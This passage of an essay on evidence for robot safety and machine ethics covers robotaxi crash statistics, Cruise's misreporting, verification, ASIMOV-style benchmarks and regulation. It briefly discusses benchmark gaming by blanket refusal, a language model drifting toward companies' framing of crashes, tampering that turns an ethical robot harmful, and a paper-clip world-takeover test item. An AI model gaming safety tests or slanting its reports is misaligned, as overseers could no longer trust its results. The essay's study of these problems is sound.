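The rate has changed since then. NHTSA (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter) reports NHTSA's estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a higher rate for the same months, 1.12, partly because the council also counts deaths on private property and deaths up to a year after the crash.

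| Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 1.12 (National Safety Council, first half of 2026) | 267 million |
| 1.10 (NHTSA, 2025) | 272 million |
| 1.09 (Kalra and Paddock) | 275 million |
| 1.02 (NHTSA, first half of 2026) | 294 million |

Waymo's 271 million miles would pass the easiest of these tests and narrowly fail the others if they included no deaths. At its recent pace of roughly 16 million miles a month, Waymo would have reached 294 million in August 2026.

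But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In San Francisco, a human driver in a Tesla caused a pile-up that hit an empty Waymo and killed a 27-year-old man. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates the crash to January 2025. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo and falling into the road, and in August 2026 a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian in Dallas. The Los Angeles Times says that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of these crashes.

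Waymo's count is zero only if it excludes crashes that other people caused. The national rate includes crashes regardless of who caused them, so comparing it with a count of only the crashes Waymo caused would be unfair to human drivers.

The institute's data allow a fairer test. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, regardless of fault. At that rate, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo had two known ones by June 2026. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The record on deaths is therefore encouraging but not conclusive, unlike the record on injuries, which chance cannot explain.

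The method works much sooner for less extreme outcomes. Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, compared with the 11 its benchmark predicts. By the same formula, the true rate is very probably at least 73% lower than the benchmark.

### After a software update

All these totals combine every version of the software Waymo has used. Waymo argues that researchers routinely pool versions when they study other safety technology, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Pooling is sensible for measuring what the fleet has done so far, but it doesn't isolate the record of the newest version, which is the one a passenger will ride with tomorrow.

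Suppose one version stays in use for a month and covers 16 million miles without a death. We could then be 95% confident only that its death rate is below 19 per 100 million miles, which is about 18 times the national rate. The version could still be far more deadly than human drivers.

Injuries happen often enough to be more useful as evidence. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have about 60 injury crashes at the company's benchmark rate and about 11 at their own past rate. If a new version had 30, the company would have strong evidence of a problem within a month. But people would already have been injured by then, so the record cannot replace a check before release.

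### When the failure is a bad moral choice

The formula is even less useful for moral dilemmas. Suppose a car has to hit one of two people once every 100 million miles. Nobody knows the real frequency, but at this rate Waymo's fleet would have faced about three dilemmas.

To show with 95% confidence that the car chooses acceptably at least nine times in ten, it would need to get 29 dilemmas right in a row, because a car that chose acceptably only 90% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of doing that. Reaching 29 dilemmas would take 2.9 billion miles, or about 15 years at the recent pace, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

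Using these records to judge how robots handle dilemmas assumes that someone could find the dilemmas and grade the choices. A federal crash report gives the worst injury and a short description of what happened. It does not list the paths the car's software evaluated and rejected, so an outsider could not tell whether the software selected whom to hit or the car failed to stop. Grading the choices would also be harder than counting deaths, because the Moral Machine's users disagreed about whom a car should spare.

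### Cruise's harm and Cruise's candour

The biggest loss of acceptance so far followed a single crash and had little to do with crash statistics. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

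Pulling over after a collision is normally the safe choice. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so an ethical reasoner using the same information would probably have approved the manoeuvre.

Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said the company had not at first shown them the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this, and a law firm it hired found that staff had tried to play the full video but had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

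Teoh and colleagues say that two infamous crashes, Cruise's and a 2018 death involving an Uber test car, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programmes. We cannot tell from Cruise's case how much of the damage came from the woman's injuries and how much from the company's lack of candour. The two problems need different remedies, because engineers can correct how a car detects a person beneath it, but that would not make the company's reports more honest.

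Waymo's later incidents do not separate the two causes either. One of its cars hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators are examining the crash, and the company has continued to expand. The child's injuries were much less severe than those in the Cruise case, and regulators have not accused Waymo of hiding them, so either difference could explain the milder reaction. An experimenter could separate the two causes by describing the same crash to everyone, then giving some people an honest company report and others a misleading one.

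The statistics also depend on the companies' candour, because the companies write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions. The data on points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. The researcher thinks the model was drifting towards the companies' framing. The descriptions also did not mention an airbag in 20 of the 112 crashes in which the structured data recorded one.

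Jonathan Adkins, who leads an association of state road safety officials, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving cars by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video. He is right when the question is how often the cars crash, but a single event can prove that a particular fault exists. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the incident revealed a fault that the company's mileage could not have shown.

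### New cities and local objections

Waymo's growth shows that many people will ride in its cars. From February to August 2026, it carried nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston, then opened its service to everyone in both cities. These riders chose the service, so their numbers do not show what other residents think.

Some objections to robotaxis have come from cities rather than riders. San Diego's council voted in September 2026 to ask California for power over when and how robotaxis operate there. One councillor complained that the city had not known when they were coming. Culver City voted to regulate where companies may charge, store and clean the cars, and Santa Monica has fought Waymo in court over noisy charging depots. Proof of a lower crash rate would not resolve complaints about noise or about who gets to decide how the cars operate.

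People also object to harms that the safety figures omit. Waymo's cars have killed animals in San Francisco, including a small dog, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that the deaths led to protests. A city supervisor urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate. Waymo replied that its cars injure fewer people, which does not address the complaint. Tesla gave animals as a reason to limit its robotaxi service in Austin when it extended the hours to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said the company was still working on avoiding pets in the dark.

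As more companies deploy driverless cars, a city will find it harder to apply Waymo's record to the cars on its own streets. Zoox, which Amazon owns, reported 18 crashes in California in the first nine months or so of 2026. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is many or few without knowing how many miles its cars drove.

### Robots on pavements, in homes and in care

Robotaxis have the most extensive public record of any kind of cognitive robot. Small delivery robots come closest in scale. Starship Technologies, which runs them on pavements and university campuses, had announced more than nine million deliveries by late 2025. Humanoid robots for the home are at a much earlier stage. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 Neo robot, with deliveries due to start in 2026. A remote human operator would be available for chores Neo has not learned. Care robots mostly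 remind people, entertain them or keep them company, and few lift or wash anyone without a human carer.

The federal crash-reporting order covers motor vehicles on public roads, so it does not apply to a humanoid in a kitchen. American safety agencies do collect reports of injuries from consumer products and medical devices, which can include robots. But these reports do not include how many hours the robots worked, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from them.

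Care robots could produce good evidence about moral decisions more quickly than cars, because they make such decisions more often. Suppose the residents of a care home refuse medicine 20 times a week, and each time a robot decides whether to remind them, wait or call a nurse. The robot would make 300 of these decisions in 15 weeks. If a panel reviewed all 300 and found none unacceptable, the care home could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such decisions were unacceptable. The panel would have to agree on what was acceptable, and the result would apply only to similar residents and the same version of the software.

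### What crashes reveal about moral reasoning

In most of Waymo's crashes, the car had little to decide. Of the 64 crashes in the institute's study, the car was standing still in 28, and the researchers thought something other than the car was the main cause in 54. A good crash record shows that the car notices hazards, keeps its distance and brakes in time. These abilities matter morally because a car that avoids emergencies seldom has to choose a victim, but it doesn't need an ethical reasoner to have them.

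A crash record can test one moral question, how the car divides risk among road users. If a planner protected passengers by passing too close to cyclists, injuries to passengers would fall much more than injuries to cyclists. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so its cars do not seem to protect their passengers by endangering other people. These figures cannot show whether the remaining risk is divided fairly, because a different planner might have protected motorcyclists better while putting passengers at slightly more risk.

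The crash record is a poor test of whether a robot follows moral rules, because a car can break a rule without hitting anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Crash figures leave out such an incident if no child is in the way, though most parents would consider it a serious failure.

The record also cannot show which rule a car would follow in a dilemma. Two fleets could have identical cameras, brakes and everyday driving, even if one always protected its passengers in a dilemma and the other always protected pedestrians. If dilemmas occurred once per 100 million miles, the fleets would differ in about three crashes after 271 million miles, and their published safety figures would look almost the same.

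## Testing a robot's moral conduct before release

A crash record shows very little about how a car would choose between two victims, so most evidence about a robot's moral conduct has to come from tests before release. Some critics think this effort is misdirected. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that the public needs safe, reliable machines, and that moral reasoning adds nothing to safety or reliability.

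### Whether trust needs a moral machine

Lawnmowers, ovens and lift doors can injure people. Manufacturers made them safer with guards, warning lights and sensors, and nobody proposed giving them ethical reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Trainers make sure a therapy dog is safe to work among frail people, but nobody expects the dog to judge right and wrong. The AI system Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, but the operator still decides what to do.

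Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They ask what the public would be trusting. If it is the algorithm, people need to see how it works. If it is the designers, people need a code of conduct, and if it is the development process, they need standards and certificates. A moral reasoner provides none of these. Its supporters also say that robots need moral reasoning because nobody can predict what complex robots will do, but this unpredictability is a poor reason to trust them.

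But some tasks involve a moral choice whatever the designer calls the machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves describe an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Fetching it puts her wishes before her health, and refusing does the opposite. They use the example to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do. The difficulty remains even if the robot cannot reason, because someone still has to choose which response to program.

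Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, answer the related objection that today's ethical robots are only "safety plus" machines. They imagine a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. This keeps the child safe, but it is also a moral act because the passer-by meant to help her. They concede that robots have no intentions, but say that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This reply is weak because an airbag also embodies the good intentions of its designers.

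Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that people can have good reason to trust a robot that does no moral reasoning. Its conduct still needs testing, because a fixed rule, such as one about wine, may be a bad rule. Researchers can compare the robot's verdicts with those of ethicists, stage physical trials, prove that its program follows a rule, or run benchmarks.

### Agreement with ethicists

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a human's. Winfield and colleagues describe a moral version of his test in which a judge sees pairs of actions, one by a human and one by a machine, and says which is less moral. The machine passes if the judge picks the human's action more often. This test may set the standard too low, because humans often behave badly and people may tolerate less harm from a machine than from a person.

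The Andersons, who designed the medicine robot described earlier, asked a panel of five ethicists whether they would have made the same decisions as a machine in several areas. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, according to Winfield and colleagues. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a carer should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change her mind, which is close to what the medicine robot has to decide. The Andersons believe machines should not act alone where ethicists disagree, so by their own standard this result is a reason to leave such cases to people.

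The panel also has just five members, so even unanimous approval is only modest evidence of what the profession thinks. If only 55% of all ethicists approved of a decision, five chosen at random would still all approve of it about one time in 20.

Arnold and Scheutz object that the test covers only a machine's decisions, not its reasoning. Suppose the robot should call a nurse in every test case where the resident is over 80, and in no others. A robot that had learned to call a nurse for anyone over 80 would get full marks, but it would not call one for a 70-year-old who had missed her heart medicine.

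### Robots that rescue other robots

An ethicist who reads a robot's decisions cannot tell whether the robot could carry them out. The roboticist Alan Winfield tested this with real robots, one acting as the rescuer and the others standing in for people in danger. The rescuer runs a simulation, which he calls a consequence engine, to predict the result of each possible next action. It then uses fixed rules to choose the action that minimises harm.

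When two robots were in danger at once, the rescuing robot sometimes wavered between them and saved neither. A 2014 New Scientist headline described it as paralysed by the choice of whom to save.

A robot that keeps recalculating can easily get stuck switching between two rescues. Suppose robots A and B are both heading for danger, and a rescuer halfway between them updates its prediction twice a second. At first A seems likely to reach danger slightly sooner, so the rescuer turns towards A. Then a sensor misjudges B's position by a centimetre, the next prediction has B reaching danger first, and the rescuer turns back. Each turn wastes time, until the rescuer is too late to reach either robot.

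An ethicist who judged these choices one at a time would find nothing wrong, because saving A is as good as saving B. The fault appears only when the robot acts on a series of choices. An engineer could make the robot keep to its first choice unless the other rescue becomes much more urgent, but someone would have to decide how much more urgent. A robot that kept to its choice too firmly would ignore a person whose danger suddenly increased.

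Physical trials are good at finding failures like this, which arise when sensing, predicting and moving must work together. They are weaker evidence of how the robot would behave outside the laboratory, because a robot playing the victim is not frail and does not panic. Winfield and colleagues point out that a care robot would have to recognise that a frail person is at greater risk than a fit one and that a nurse in the room changes the situation. The number of runs also matters, since a robot that wavers one time in ten has about a one-in-three chance of completing ten runs without wavering.

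In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield answers his title's question with "not very" and calls his robot an "ethical zombie" because it cannot choose how to behave or justify what it did. Four years later, he and his colleagues knew of only five demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories. One of these robots monitored conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser and could warn the adviser that the patient had previously reacted badly to a medicine.

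### Proving that a program obeys a rule

However many trials a robot passes, it may fail the next one. *Formal verification* can rule out some failures. An engineer states a rule in precise logical terms, describes the program in the same terms, and uses software to prove that the program can never break the rule.

Suppose a care robot must never enter a bedroom without permission. Its decision depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the resident has given permission, whether she has since withdrawn it, and whether the door is open. These facts have eight possible combinations, and testing software can check them all. Thirty such facts would have more than a billion combinations, but the software can often check large groups of them at once.

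The proof covers permission as the program records it. If the robot's speech recognition transcribes "don't come in" as "come in", the robot will enter against the resident's wishes, and the proof will still be correct. The proof also doesn't show that the rule is a good one. A resident who has collapsed behind her door cannot give permission, so a robot that obeys the rule perfectly will leave her on the floor. The engineer could add an exception for emergencies and prove that the robot obeys the new rule, but no proof can establish whether she should add it.

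Formal verification suits robots that reason with explicit logical rules. Winfield and colleagues describe a robot that guards a prisoner of war and must decide whether to respond to an attack with violence. Its rules about which actions are forbidden, permitted or obligatory are written in a logic that engineers can verify. Arnold and Scheutz recommend verification instead of a moral Turing test, but for them verification includes checking whether a decision is justifiable, which a formal proof cannot establish.

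The method is much harder to apply to a robot run by a large language model. No line of the model's code contains the bedroom rule, and nobody can list everything the robot's camera might see.

### Benchmarks for robots run by language and vision models

Researchers mostly test these robots with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early example, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV. Given a situation and an instruction, a model must judge whether the instruction is undesirable. In one case, a child watches a recycling robot sort rubbish, and the instruction is to ignore the child and crush the rubbish. The researchers based the situations on hospital injury reports and on ordinary photographs digitally edited to add hazards.

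The score is the share of a model's answers that match human judgements. The best score was 84.3%, so the model disagreed with people on roughly one instruction in six. The researchers got this score by giving the model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language.

They also had a language model improve such rules by inventing cases in which they failed. Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human would forbid life-saving surgery, so the process changed it into a rule about minimising harm. The new rule is better, but a robot that must minimise harm needs a way to compare amounts of it, which brings back the problem of measurement.

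In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models on the next version, ASIMOV-2.0, and found that they were better at recognising danger than at avoiding it. The leading models identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92% of the time on average. The best score for judging whether an action was safe was 74%. When asked to point to objects that a robot could handle within its physical limits, such as a maximum weight, the models broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

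*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports the same gap in other benchmarks from those years. In one set of simulated household tasks, models refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In another, even models that were good at perceiving hazards refused almost none.

Newer models do much better on some tests. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks while another model controls its movements. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells customer-service AI, lists the safety scores DeepMind published for ER 2, its predecessor and two general-purpose models.

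| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

These tests cover physical limits and awareness of people nearby. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model stops a humanoid robot when someone is near and lets it resume only once the area is clear. This is valuable, but it is the kind of safety van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask for and involves no moral dilemma.

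DeepMind also ran the comparison itself, and it does not treat the scores as proof that the model is ready for dangerous work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a document about the model's uses and limits, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation. This would rule out care robots and self-driving cars.

Recent benchmarks put more emphasis on what a model does when it controls a robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which according to Google DeepMind's *Evals* tests four abilities:

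- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- stopping the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- recognising tasks that the robot probably cannot do
- asking a human for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

*Inspect Robots* (2026) put six current models in control of robot arms and gave them four unsafe instructions. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. Refusing most of the time is a low standard for a robot in a family home, and four instructions cover very little of what an owner might ask.

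A robot could get a perfect score for refusing dangerous tasks by refusing every task. In the IS-Bench benchmark, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but less successful at their tasks. Refusal also doesn't help once a task has gone wrong, as when a robot is carrying hot soup and the bowl starts to slip. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) therefore also tests whether a model can judge if the robot should recover by itself or a human should take over.

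Good answers to questions do not guarantee good conduct. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that a model's scores on questions do not establish that it can control a robot competently, and that establishing this requires a separate test of the whole system. Results from one robot may also not apply to another. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which includes a safety test, covers 47 robots of nine types, from humanoids to a wheeled car.

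### Tests without an answer key

An engineer can check a thermometer against a more accurate one, but nobody has a more accurate moral judge to check a robot against. Moral tests therefore measure whether a robot agrees with people, gives consistent verdicts or follows a stated rule.

Benchmarks can hide this problem by leaving out difficult cases. Jindal and colleagues had five people answer each question about their written scenarios, then removed the scenarios on which the five disagreed too much. This makes sense for a question about whether a pill will poison a toddler, where disagreement probably means the question is unclear. But people disagree about moral dilemmas even when the question is clear, so the same filter would remove the cases that most need testing.

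The original ASIMOV includes dilemmas, but some are easy. One is whether an AI that has to make as many paper clips as possible should take over the world economy. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as desirable is subjective and varies between people.

A robot could do well on every kind of test and still act wrongly. Suppose a care robot gives little weight to refusals from residents with dementia and keeps urging them to take their tablets. The ethicists on the panel assume that people with dementia can't make such decisions, so they agree with all its verdicts. The robot always gives the same verdict in the same case, and engineers have proved that it never breaks its rule. In physical trials, it always brings the right tablets to the right person.

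A woman with early dementia refuses a sleeping tablet because the last one made her fall. She understands her situation, but the robot keeps urging her to take it until she gives in.

Experts who mark a test can all share the same mistake, as doctors did when they used the old kidney formula, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. A program that agreed with those doctors would have scored well on any test they marked.

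Tests are more useful when people already agree on the rule. If everyone accepts that a robot must not enter a bedroom without permission except in an emergency, a tester can mark its behaviour right or wrong. Testing can therefore provide stronger evidence that a robot follows moral rules than that it has good moral judgement.

### Whether numbers make testing easier

Testers can examine a numerical reasoner more thoroughly than a language model. Suppose a care robot multiplies its score for the harm of a missed dose by 3 and its score for the resident's autonomy by 2, and calls a nurse if the harm total is higher. If a firm refusal scores 4 for autonomy, the autonomy total is 8, so the robot calls a nurse when harm scores more than about 2.7. If a tester lowers the weight on harm from 3 to 2, the threshold rises to 4.

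A tester can work out, without running the robot, exactly which cases a change to its numerical ethics would affect. With a language model, she would have to ask many questions and hope that its answers to the ones she hadn't asked followed the same pattern.

For example, a tester examining Narayanan's highway reasoner this way could require the car to take control whenever it is about to hit the vehicle ahead, then have a computer search for exceptions. The computer would soon find the case described earlier, in which the reasoner stays undecided although a crash is imminent. However, it would find this gap only if the tester had thought of the requirement.

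People can also read and edit rules written in ordinary language, which is partly why Sermanet and colleagues recommend constitutions. But nobody can tell exactly what a language model will do with the words "minimise harm", whereas the effect of multiplying by 3 is certain. Still, a resident's daughter can understand a rule about bedrooms more easily than what a weight of 3 means for her mother.

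Reading the weights does not show that they are justified. The tester knows that one version calls a nurse at 2.7 and the other at 4, and she can predict everything each will do, but she can't determine from the arithmetic which one the care home should use.

Designers also have to protect a robot from tampering after they test it. Vanderelst and Winfield found in 2018 that small changes can make an ethical robot behave harmfully. A robot that can predict what will hurt people already has some of the information it would need to hurt them. A test result applies only to the version tested, so a care home needs to know that its robot is still running that version.

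Sermanet and colleagues suggest a guarded, physically separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body, much like the serial coupling described earlier. They have not built it, and they say their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

Winfield and colleagues propose continuing the testing after release, with a probationary period in which the robot logs every ethical decision and a panel reviews them all. If the probation went well, investigators would then examine only accidents and near misses.

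Such a panel would read about the woman and her sleeping tablet only after the robot had worn her down. If its members were all ethicists who shared the designers' view of dementia, they might approve of what the robot did. Winfield and colleagues want the panel to also include users, lawyers and representatives of civil society, which would make it more likely that someone took her side.

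## Who sets the numbers and who answers for harm

Besides a sympathetic panel, the woman whose robot wore her down needs someone with the power to change the robot's weights and someone who must compensate her if the tablet makes her fall. Kuipers points out that for now only the humans involved, such as the designer, manufacturer or owner, care what happens when a robot fails in its responsibilities. Anyone who trusts a robot is therefore partly trusting these people.

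In *Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019), the record of a seminar on machine ethics, the political theorist Kai Spiekermann distinguishes two kinds of trust. People who rely on a car expect it to work and are disappointed if it breaks down, whereas people who rely on a friend expect commitment and feel betrayed if the friend lets them down. If a car hit a cyclist because of a worn brake, its owner would be disappointed. But if the manufacturer had secretly programmed the car to put passengers before cyclists, the public would feel that the manufacturer, not the car, had betrayed them.

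### Four candidates

Unless the law intervenes, the manufacturer sets the weights. It knows what its sensors can tell apart, and it can correct a bad weight across a fleet overnight. But it sells cars to the people who ride in them, which gives it a reason to favor them over pedestrians. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz safety manager told the magazine Car and Driver that the company's cars would save their own occupants first. After an outcry, the parent company, Daimler, said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives.

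Users could set the weights instead. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial that runs from protecting the passenger to protecting everyone else. An expert commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry did not propose such a dial, but gave a good reason for one in its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017). A driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing, and can either go over the cliff or drive on towards them. A human driver decides whether to risk his own life. In an automated car, a programmer has already made that life-or-death decision for him, even if it is the correct one.

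However, a dial lets people shift risk onto others. Suppose the selfish setting lowers a driver's own yearly risk of death by 1 in a million but adds 2 in a million to other people's combined risk. Each driver gains by choosing it, whatever the rest do. If they all choose it and share the added risk equally, each driver's risk ends up 1 in a million higher than if nobody had. In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, Gogoll and Müller (2017) make a similar argument for a compulsory setting.

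Users have a stronger claim to control the settings of a care robot, because a resident who prefers independence to health takes most of the risk herself. The German commission also discussed such robots and held that patients must keep the right to decide whether to take their medicine. Someone would still have to decide whether the resident, her daughter or the care home controls the settings.

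A public vote would include the pedestrians and cyclists whom manufacturers and car owners can ignore. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) simulated such a vote in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They modelled each player's preferences from answers to the Moral Machine game, then combined the players' predicted votes to decide new dilemmas. But a majority can vote to put a minority at greater risk, and the game's players favoured executives over homeless people.

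Votes can also go round in circles. Imagine three equal groups of voters with these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Protect passengers | Protect pedestrians | Fewest deaths |
| Group 2 | Protect pedestrians | Fewest deaths | Protect passengers |
| Group 3 | Fewest deaths | Protect passengers | Protect pedestrians |

Two-thirds prefer protecting passengers to protecting pedestrians, two-thirds prefer protecting pedestrians to having the fewest deaths, and two-thirds prefer the fewest deaths to protecting passengers. If officials hold votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can determine which option wins.

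A regulator can bind every manufacturer, so that none loses customers by protecting pedestrians. People can also challenge its rules in court. But the German commission worried about the state prescribing the "correct" choice when a citizen's life is at stake. Regulators also depend on the industry for expertise. The commission's members included senior people from Daimler and Volkswagen, as well as a consumer advocate and a bishop.

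No single party should set all the numbers. A sensible division would let regulators forbid certain inputs after public consultation, let manufacturers choose and publish weights within those limits, and let users adjust whatever mainly affects themselves.

### What Germany forbids

The German commission preferred to set limits rather than assign weights. It said that a car should drive so defensively that dilemmas do not arise, and that if harm is unavoidable, the car must put human life before animals and property. The commission thought that a choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with one of the members, has the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

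Its ninth rule, on unavoidable accidents, strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another and forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who are not involved. Yet under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

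The commission reconciled these statements by comparing programming that minimises casualties to vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers the risk for everyone. Such programming is acceptable on the same terms, if it reduces every road user's risk equally.

This condition can be tested. Suppose a new setting cuts a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60. If the risk falls by 40% for passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists alike, they all had reason to accept the setting in advance. If deaths among motorcyclists rise from 10 to 15, the setting fails the test even though total deaths fell.

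When several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them, choosing the course that would kill the fewest seemed reasonable, but the commission's members reached no full consensus and asked for more research.

In 2021 Germany put part of this into law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill, requires driverless vehicles in approved areas to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not give either more weight because of personal characteristics. The rule was still in force in May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

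The statutory rule is narrower than the commission's. It does not mention offsetting victims or sacrificing uninvolved people, so its wording leaves open whether a car may swerve into one person to save five. The constitution may settle the question, because the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The court reasoned that doing so would treat them as mere instruments.

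### A reasoner that takes age as an input

Narayanan's reasoner for the child and the pavement would fail the German test if a manufacturer put it in a driverless car, because a pedestrian's age can determine whom the car hits. The government's explanation of its bill lists age first among the forbidden features. The manufacturer must formally declare that the vehicle meets the technical requirements, and could not truthfully do so for this car.

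Deleting the age input would remove the violation, but the car would then have no way to choose when both paths are highly dangerous. The designer would need a tie-breaker that ignores who the people are, such as braking and staying in lane.

The car could not ignore age altogether, either. German traffic rules require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children and older people, and driverless cars must obey the same rules. The car therefore has to recognise a child to drive past her carefully, but disregard her age if a collision with someone becomes unavoidable.

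A harder case is a planner that uses age only to predict injuries. Suppose a given impact would kill an 80-year-old 30% of the time and a 30-year-old 10% of the time. A planner that minimises expected deaths would steer towards the younger person, even though it gives both lives equal weight. The government's explanation also lists physical constitution as a forbidden feature, so on a plain reading the planner breaks the rule. A court might disagree, since age affects only the estimated chance of death and not the weight given to each life.

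An inspector could check for either kind of weighting by running the same emergency twice and changing only the pedestrian's age. If the car takes a different course the second time, age influenced the decision. Germany's motor transport authority could ask for such a test, because the approval ordinance reproduced by Verkehrslexikon provides for a catalogue of test scenarios and lets the authority demand further information from the manufacturer.

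### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for driving but no rule for choosing between potential victims. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

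The standard is higher than average driving, but nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers alone, so inspectors will have to rely partly on scenarios, much as driving examiners do. For example, when a football rolls out from behind a parked van, a careful driver slows down before any child appears. A car that does not slow down does not meet the standard, even if no child follows.

The standard gives little guidance on dilemmas, since learners can pass a driving test without having to say whom they would hit in an unavoidable crash. Ministers could add a rule like Germany's to the safety principles, but the Act does not require them to.

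The Act is clearer about who answers for the car. Each self-driving vehicle must have an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds what they need, and Cruise's conduct in California suggests that a company might do so.

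### Robots under EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers many robots that do not drive on roads, such as factory arms and machines that carry laundry around a care home. If a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale. Software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety decisions, and manufacturers must ensure the data are kept for a year.

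The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside assessment. Providers must manage risks, keep logs and technical documents, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval law.

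Neither law sets how much weight a robot must give autonomy relative to harm. A manufacturer that had assessed and documented the risks could comply with both laws whether its robot gave a resident's refusal a weight of 2 or 20. Inspectors could find the number but would have no legal figure to compare it with.

### Who pays

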